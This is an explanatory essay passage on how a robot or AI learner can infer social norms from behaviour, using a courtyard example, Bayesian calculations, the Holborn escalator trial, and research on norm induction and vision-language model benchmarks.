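Bas and Mascaro (2023), in *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors*, kept the movement the same and changed only the surroundings. They showed 15-month-olds animated shapes with eyes. One shape led a yellow circle to stars through a winding maze whose walls left no shorter way. Another led the circle along the same route with no walls, though both could have gone almost straight to the stars. For a second group of infants, the circle watched the two leaders but didn't follow them.

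Each infant then saw one film in which the circle approached the efficient leader and another in which it approached the inefficient one. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. Those who had seen the circle follow both leaders looked for an average of 21.4 seconds when it approached the efficient leader and 14.0 seconds when it approached the inefficient one, as if they had expected it to prefer the leader it had followed on a pointless detour. Those who had seen the circle only watch looked longer when it approached the inefficient leader, averaging 17.5 seconds compared with 10.1 for the efficient one. Looking time depended reliably on the combination of the infant's group and the leader approached, but not on either alone.

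Bas and Mascaro argue that two individuals may independently take the same efficient route because the surroundings favour it, but are unlikely to make the same needless detour by chance. If they do, one has probably influenced the other, or they both know something. The same reasoning applies to strangers who walk round the lawn in dry weather, but they may be avoiding thorns they both know about rather than following a rule.

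The experiment had only 16 infants in each group, all from one part of France. The researchers say the infants may have been responding to how predictable each leader was rather than how efficient. They didn't test whether infants thought anyone ought to take the winding route, and leave that question to future studies.

### A new rule on an old escalator

Sometimes an institution changes a rule for its own reasons and leaves the surroundings almost unchanged. Since 1911, London Underground has asked passengers to stand on the right of its escalators and walk on the left. For three weeks in late 2015, it kept the escalators at Holborn station the same but asked people leaving in the morning rush hour to stand on both sides, first on one escalator, then on two and finally on three.

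Harrison, Kukadia and colleagues (2016) found in *Report on Holborn Pilot for Standing on Both Sides of Escalators* that passengers stood on both sides only while staff were there to encourage them, and that the trial produced no lasting change. A request should have had little effect if passengers had walked on the left purely for convenience, and some of the change should have continued after the staff left if passengers had adopted the new rule as a norm. They seem more likely to have been responding to the staff in front of them, though the three-week trial may have been too short to replace a custom over a century old.

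The trial also changed the surroundings, because anyone who stands on the left blocks everyone behind them. Some staff in plain clothes did this deliberately, and by the third week some regular passengers were doing it too. A passenger stuck behind them stood still whether or not she accepted the rule. The passengers who chose to stand on the left are better evidence that the rule was catching on, but Harrison and colleagues don't say how many there were.

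Other weaknesses make the size of the effect uncertain. A technical fault prevented the team from using the security cameras, so the evidence about compliance comes mostly from staff observations. The team counted about 12,745 passengers on one escalator during the second week's tests, when people could still walk on it, and 16,220 in the third week, when staff asked everyone to stand. That is an increase of 27 per cent, but fewer trains were cancelled in the third week, and the team had no counts from before the trial. Standing-only escalators also carried more people in a later six-month trial. The Independent's *It is faster to stand on the escalator rather than walk* reports up to 151 passengers a minute on them, compared with about 115 where people could walk. These figures don't show why people stand.

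The Underground also provides a comparison in which the rule stays the same and the surroundings differ. Harrison and colleagues cite a study by Davis and Dutta which found that fewer people walk up taller escalators, although the custom of walking on the left applies throughout the network. They estimated that 40 per cent of passengers would be willing to walk up Holborn's 24-metre rise. Effort is the obvious explanation, but the stations' passengers also differ, and people who aren't commuting tend to stand.

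A strike temporarily changes people's surroundings without changing any rule about which way they should go. Harrison and colleagues describe research by Larcom and colleagues on London commuters, who normally try too few alternative routes. When a strike forced them to experiment, they could discover better routes and switch to them. A learner that had seen them take a longer route every day might have treated a norm as a likely explanation, when the commuters just hadn't tried a shorter one.

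### Waiting, simulating, altering and asking

Waiting for such events is the least intrusive option, since the learner only watches what would have happened anyway, although recording people for months can still intrude on them. The learner can't choose what changes, however, and several things may change at once. A college might open its lawn only on graduation day, when the courtyard is full of visitors who don't know where the thorns are. As with pavement closures, changes with unrelated causes are the most useful.

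In a simulation, the learner can create all four situations in the two-by-two table as often as it likes without hurting anybody. This helps with planning, since the learner could find out in advance, for example, that lifting the ban alone will show almost nothing if the thorns are also worth 50 metres. But simulated walkers respond to a norm only as their designer expects, so they aren't evidence of what real walkers care about. Putting real people in a virtual courtyard would help with the norm but not with the thorns, because virtual thorns don't hurt.

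Changing the real courtyard gives the strongest evidence if the change affects only one factor. The college could open the lawn on randomly chosen dry days and close it afterwards. If people return to the pavement each time it closes, neither habit nor a gradual change in the crowd explains it well. The learner must not announce that the lawn is open without the college's permission, since that would be a lie and could get people into trouble. If there may be thorns, somebody should inspect the ground before inviting anyone onto it. Repeated openings could also weaken the norm permanently, especially if they leave a worn track across the grass.

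Even a polite request can meet resistance. At Holborn, the planners first intended to have uniformed staff stand on the left to block people from walking, but after considering the risk of assault they rejected this as too confrontational. Passengers still complained that the trial made them late or took away their choice to walk, and one man pushed a child aside to get past.

Asking people is quicker, and it is the only one of these methods that addresses the individual case directly. The learner can ask the woman whether she would have crossed on Tuesday if the lawn had been open. Such questions can change one factor at a time, unlike the expert queries used in imitation learning, which ask only what to do in a given situation. The learner could ask what she would do if nobody minded but the ground stayed the same, and then if the ground were perfectly smooth but people still minded. It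 should first ask an open question about why she goes round, because mentioning a ban may convince her that there is one.

Her answers may be wrong. Someone who has absorbed a norm may not think to mention it, and someone who dislikes thorns may give a different reason to sound considerate. People can also misjudge how a change will turn out. In the first week at Holborn, passengers often told staff that standing on both sides wouldn't work, but later they said instead that they didn't like it.

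Suppose 70 per cent of people whom a norm keeps off the grass say they would cross an open lawn, and 20 per cent of those avoiding thorns say the same. One such answer favours the norm by 3.5 to 1, much less than the 19 to 1 from seeing someone cross. Three independent answers would favour it by about 43 to 1, but if three colleagues have already discussed the lawn with each other, their answers may count as only one.

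The learner should also consider whom it asks. The gardener probably knows most about the thorns, and the caretaker about what the college forbids, but neither necessarily knows whether other people mind. Regular walkers are more likely to know, though they may not want to admit that they cross when nobody is looking. They will answer more honestly if the learner doesn't keep their names, which it doesn't need in order to find out whether there is a norm.

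## Combining the evidence and deciding how to act

No single test in the courtyard can show whether there is a norm. A walker on the pavement may be avoiding thorns or obeying a norm, a rebuke may come from a busybody, and someone who crosses an open lawn may not care about a ban. Bayes' rule lets the learner combine all three observations, because an explanation has to fit all of them to end up probable.

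Suppose the learner assigns a probability of 0.5 to plain convenience, 0.3 to hidden thorns and 0.2 to a norm, and that the thorns or the norm would matter as much as 50 metres of walking. After each observation, the learner multiplies each explanation's probability by the chance of that observation under that explanation, then divides by the total so that the three add up to 1. The courtyard choice model gives the chance of taking each route.

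| | Convenience | Thorns | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting probability (assumed)** | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Chance that a dry-day walker takes the pavement | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **After one walker takes it** | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Chance that the next walker crosses | 0.88 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Chance that a crossing draws a rebuke (assumed) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| **After a crossing and a rebuke** | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
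| Chance that a walker crosses on an open day | 0.88 | 0.047 | 0.88 |
| **After one does** | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.77 |

In the first step, the products are 0.060, 0.286 and 0.191, which add up to 0.536, and 0.191/0.536 is 0.36. (Some rows don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.)

In the second step, the crossing and the rebuke support opposite explanations. The crossing alone would raise the probability of convenience to 0.70 and lower the probability of a norm to 0.12. The rebuke then raises the probability of a norm to 0.68. A learner that counted the rebuke but left out the crossing that prompted it would put that probability at 0.83.

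Evidence from the open day nearly rules out thorns as the explanation, but it doesn't help distinguish a norm from convenience, since we would expect people to cross an open lawn in either case. To tell those two apart, the learner needs to observe people when the lawn is closed again. One more independent walker who took the pavement on a closed, dry day would raise the probability of a norm to 0.96.

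The starting probabilities, the rebuke rates, and the choice model's 50-metre penalties and sensitivity to distance are all guesses. The next table shows the results of repeating all three steps with one guess changed at a time. When the norm's starting probability changes, convenience and thorns split the remaining probability in the same proportion as before.

| Change | Final probability of a norm |
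|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| The norm starts at 0.05 | 0.41 |
| The norm starts at 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Only 10% of crossings draw a rebuke when there is a norm | 0.45 |
| 5% of crossings draw a rebuke when there is only convenience | 0.58 |
| The norm is worth 30 metres instead of 50 | 0.94 |

In the last result, a weaker norm comes out as more probable because seeing someone cross counts less against a norm that people break more often. Three observations are too few to outweigh the guesses.

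The calculation also covers only the explanations that someone put into it. If people go round the lawn out of habit, or if it is both thorny and forbidden, the three probabilities will still add up to 1, even though the true explanation isn't among them.

### Walkers who follow one another

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the observations are independent under each explanation. When five people leave a lecture together, their departures aren't independent.

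Seeing one person walk on the pavement on a dry day favours a norm over convenience by about 8 to 1, so seeing five people who chose independently would favour it by about 33,000 to 1. The evidence is much weaker if each follower copies the person in front four times out of five and otherwise chooses for herself. Someone following a person on the pavement then takes it with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.82 if there is no norm, and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.99 if there is one. Each of the four followers therefore multiplies the ratio by only about 1.2. The whole group favours the norm by about 17 to 1, about twice the ratio from the first walker alone.

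A learner seldom knows how much people copy each other, so a cautious learner could count each group as a single walker. It could do the same with robots that run the same software and with onlookers who object because they heard someone else object.

### Agreement among people who want different things

Copying is less of a worry when people arrive separately and have different aims. Suppose a student is late for a lecture, a visitor wants to photograph the sundial in the middle of the lawn, and a child is chasing a ball, and all three stop at the edge of the grass. Without a norm, if one person in five has a private reason to keep off, such as a fondness for the roses, the chance that all three do is 0.2³, or 0.008. With a norm, if each keeps off with the choice model's probability of 95 per cent, the chance that all three do is 0.95³, or about 0.86, so a shared norm explains the behaviour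 far better than three separate private reasons.

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan build a learner on this idea. The learner assumes that everyone else knows and mostly follows the same norms while pursuing their own desires. It can therefore pool its observations of everyone without having to work out what each person believes about the norms.

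The learner starts with 68 candidate norms and gives each a probability of 0.05. For each candidate, it works out what the others would probably do if that norm were the only one in force, then raises or lowers the candidate's probability according to what they actually do. This is rule induction, or inferring general rules from particular cases. The method is only approximately Bayesian, because a full calculation would have to consider every possible combination of the 68 norms.

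Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested a newcomer in a simulated world with apple orchards, private territories and a river that gets dirty. Three experienced agents followed up to five norms, such as a ban on taking apples from other agents' territory and a duty for cleaners to clean the river. The newcomer saw no punishments. It counted a norm as learned once the norm's probability reached 0.95. If that probability starts at 0.05, reaching 0.95 takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 361 to 1.

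| Share of the 300-step episode seen, with five real norms | Real norms that the newcomer learned | Learned norms that were real |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 47% |
| 50% | 57% | 43% |
| 75% | 79% | 34% |
| 100% | 83% | 32% |

By the end, the newcomer had learned roughly four of the five real norms, and about nine that didn't exist. Watching for longer led it to learn more of both.

Some of the false norms came from the mistake a courtyard learner has to avoid. The newcomer concluded that agents mustn't move when more than 55 per cent of the river was dirty, but the river seldom got that dirty because the cleaners kept cleaning it. The newcomer also made the opposite error. Farmers had a duty to pay their cleaners, but they had to chase the cleaners to do so and often failed, and the newcomer's belief in this norm averaged only 0.4.

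Other false norms overlapped with real ones. The method updates each candidate separately, so finding one good explanation doesn't make the others less probable. The three-way calculation in the courtyard avoids this by requiring the probabilities of the explanations to add up to a fixed total.

The experiment also tests agreement across different desires less strongly than the theory suggests, because although the agents had different roles, they all received the same reward for eating an apple.

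Agreement among people with different aims helps rule out private tastes, but even perfect agreement can't rule out a physical obstacle that they all face. Thorns would stop the student, the visitor and the child with the same probability as a ban, 0.86, so their agreement doesn't change the odds between the two. To rule out thorns, the learner needs people whose bodies or equipment differ, such as a walker in thick boots who still goes round.

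Scheutz and Little go further in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* and treat agreement as sufficient. Their learner watches shoppers in a simulated supermarket. If everyone it has seen in a situation did the same thing, it treats that action as obligatory. If they did different things, it treats all of those actions as permitted. It treats anything it hasn't seen as forbidden. They concede that an "obligatory" action may merely be the best one available. The policy is safe, and the learner broke no norms in the shopping task. In the courtyard, however, it would classify the pavement as obligatory after seeing one person walk on it, and as optional once it saw someone cross.

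Learners can even come to share norms that did not exist beforehand. In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together with no experienced agents. Each tried out norms it thought might exist, and the others took this as evidence that those norms did exist. Many of the norms they settled on were pointless, such as not moving while facing east.

### Where the starting probabilities come from

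The 0.05 in that experiment was a design choice. In the courtyard, the learner could do better with records of how common bans and hidden hazards are on other lawns. A newcomer without such records might ask a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in words. These models were trained on a great deal of writing about how people behave.

Language models answer questions about simple, familiar norms well. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o correctly answered 98.75 per cent of questions about five norms when the stories were told in text, and 92.5 per cent when they were told in pictures. The models did worse on metanorms, which are norms about how to treat people who break or enforce other norms.

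Everyday scenes are harder. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions about short first-person videos. The model must choose the most appropriate next action and the best justification for it. The best model got both right 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 92.4 per cent for people.

Newer models score higher, though the scores aren't directly comparable. In *EgoGapBench*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) selected 543 of these questions in which another person was doing something. Gemini 3 Flash answered 66.9 per cent of them correctly. When they replaced the option "none of the above" with the other person's action, accuracy fell to 32.4 per cent, and the model picked the new option more than half the time. Accuracy fell only to 62.6 per cent when the new option came from an unrelated video, so the larger drop was mostly due to the model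 choosing an action it could see someone doing.

A learner that wants a starting probability from the model would be safer showing it a picture of the empty courtyard. If the picture includes people on the pavement, the model's answer may partly reflect their presence, and the learner would count the same evidence twice when it considers them in the next step.

A good score on EgoNormia doesn't show that a model can tell physical reasons from social ones. The benchmark's seven categories of norm include safety as well as privacy and politeness, so keeping away from mud can count as following a norm. Each justification is also paired with a particular action, so the model never has to choose between two reasons for doing the same thing.

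Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NoRA*, get closer by asking models to propose actions themselves and link each one to visible facts and reasons. They also dispute some of EgoNormia's answers. For example, in a video of someone mowing a lawn, the official answer is about clearing up afterwards and leaves out the immediate need to mow safely. The best of the 12 models they compared scored 0.385 out of 1, but this is not a percentage of norms understood. When three people each named one action for 30 of the clips, their answers matched the reference actions with an average score of only 0.257. Models often proposed a plausible action but linked it to the wrong reasons. In the courtyard, such a model might correctly propose going round but not help in deciding why.

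Two other tests separate what works from what is allowed:

- Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, built 550 simulated scenes in which an agent can reach its goal with or without breaking an unstated norm, such as using a pedestrian crossing. Three leading models reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7 per cent. They did better when given a hint about the kind of norm involved, so they often had the knowledge and didn't apply it.
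- *NormGym* uses 50 arbitrary norms that a model can't have learned beforehand, and in every test the shortest route breaks the norm. After 200 steps in a community, the best model completed its task without a violation in 55.3 per cent of tests. The models sometimes learned from being punished themselves, but made little use of what happened to others.

Neither compares a norm and a hidden hazard as rival explanations of the same behaviour, which is the courtyard's central problem. A model's knowledge is also uneven. *NormViz* (2026) tested 21 vision-language models on norms from 16 countries and found some countries consistently harder than others. A learner could therefore use a model's answer as a starting probability for familiar norms, but should first check how often such answers have been right where the learner operates. In the sensitivity table, raising the norm's starting probability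 from 0.05 to 0.60 increased the final figure from 0.41 to 0.95, so a confident but mistaken model could badly distort the result.

### A robot that learned who owned what

Before such models existed, researchers had to give robots the relevant concepts by hand. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, programmed a Baxter robot with a vocabulary that included ownership, colour and location. People told it which actions they allowed on particular objects, and the robot looked for simple rules that fitted these examples.

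They tested the system in simulation with 20 coloured blocks, 15 of which belonged to three people. The hidden rules prohibited throwing away anything that someone owned, picking up one particular person's blocks, and collecting red blocks. When the system was given ownership information and examples covering half of the blocks, its rules correctly predicted 94.5 per cent of permissions. With examples covering a quarter of the blocks, they predicted 78.7 per cent correctly, compared with 58.3 per cent for assuming that everything was allowed. With so few examples, the rules it found were often quite different from the real ones, even where their predictions were right.

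In a separate test, the system had to throw away every block that the rules allowed it to, and a simulated instructor corrected each mistake. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a system that couldn't learn norms. It learned quickly, but the instructor told it outright when an action was forbidden. This spared it the hardest part of the problem, which is working out whether someone is avoiding an object because of a norm or because it is heavy.

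Tan and colleagues also guarded against the double counting that a courtyard learner risks. Their system guessed an object's owner from the object's position and who had last handled it, and revised the guess when someone forbade an action. They did not use the revised guesses to train the part of the system that made the first ones, because learning from its own conclusions would have made the system overconfident.

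### Keep to the pavement, cross or ask

The robot acted on a belief only if its confidence was above a threshold that the user had set. If it was 75 per cent sure that someone owned a wallet, it would refuse to throw the wallet away only if the threshold was below 75 per cent. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer similarly followed a norm only once it assigned the norm a probability of at least 0.95. With that threshold, a learner that gave the courtyard norm a probability of 0.77 would walk across the grass.

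The right threshold depends on how bad a needless detour and a broken norm would each be. Suppose we measure losses in metres of walking, and taking the pavement has a loss of 20 compared with crossing harmless, permitted grass. Crossing has a loss of 50 if there are thorns and 200 if there is a norm. Asking someone has a loss of 10, and we assume for now that the answer is always right. The expected loss of each choice is the sum of its losses under the three explanations, weighted by their probabilities of 0.22, 0.01 and 0.77.

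| Choice | If only convenience | If thorns | If a norm | Expected cost, one trip | Expected cost, 50 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the pavement | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Cross | 0 | 50 | 200 | About 154 | About 7,700 |
| Ask, then take the better route | 10 | 30 | 30 | About 26 | About 790 |

For one trip, keeping to the pavement is best because the detour is short, and making it is less trouble than finding out whether it is necessary. For a delivery robot that asks once and makes 50 trips, asking is better, and the benefit outweighs the trouble of asking by the third trip. Even with thorns ruled out, crossing without asking would be best for a single trip only if the norm's probability were below about 5.6 per cent.

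If there is a norm against crossing and somebody mistakenly tells the robot to go ahead, each crossing is worse than taking the pavement by the equivalent of 180 metres. With these figures, asking stops being worthwhile once people give this wrong answer more than about 3 per cent of the time, even if asking has no other drawback. The robot should therefore ask someone likely to know, such as the caretaker, and stop crossing if anyone objects. Asking permission can also avoid a violation altogether, and Zhao and colleagues count it among the ways to comply.

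The 200 metres is the hardest figure to justify, because it puts other people's objections on the same scale as the robot's time. Whoever sets it should consult the people who use the courtyard. The importance of a delay can also change. If the robot is carrying a defibrillator and the extra 14 seconds are worth 500 metres of ordinary walking, crossing is the better choice even at 0.77, and the norm probably has an exception for emergencies.

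### Judging someone else's claim to have learned a norm

Someone who reads that a robot or a researcher has discovered a norm can ask these questions in order. A bad answer to an early one makes the later ones matter less.

1. What would people have done without the norm, and did anyone estimate this separately from what they did?
2. Did the norm ever require something inconvenient? If the easiest action was always the compliant one, the behaviour says little.
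3. Which other explanations did the claim consider? Hidden hazards, habit and ignorance of the shortcut should be on the list.
4. How many independent observations were there, once people who copied each other count as one?
5. Did anyone object to a violation as a violation, rather than warn of a danger or protect their own interests?
6. Did behaviour change when the rule changed and the surroundings stayed the same?
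7. Where did the starting probabilities come from, and does the conclusion survive reasonable changes to them?
8. How many false norms did the method report along with the real ones? Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer found 83 per cent of the real norms, which sounds much better without the other figure.
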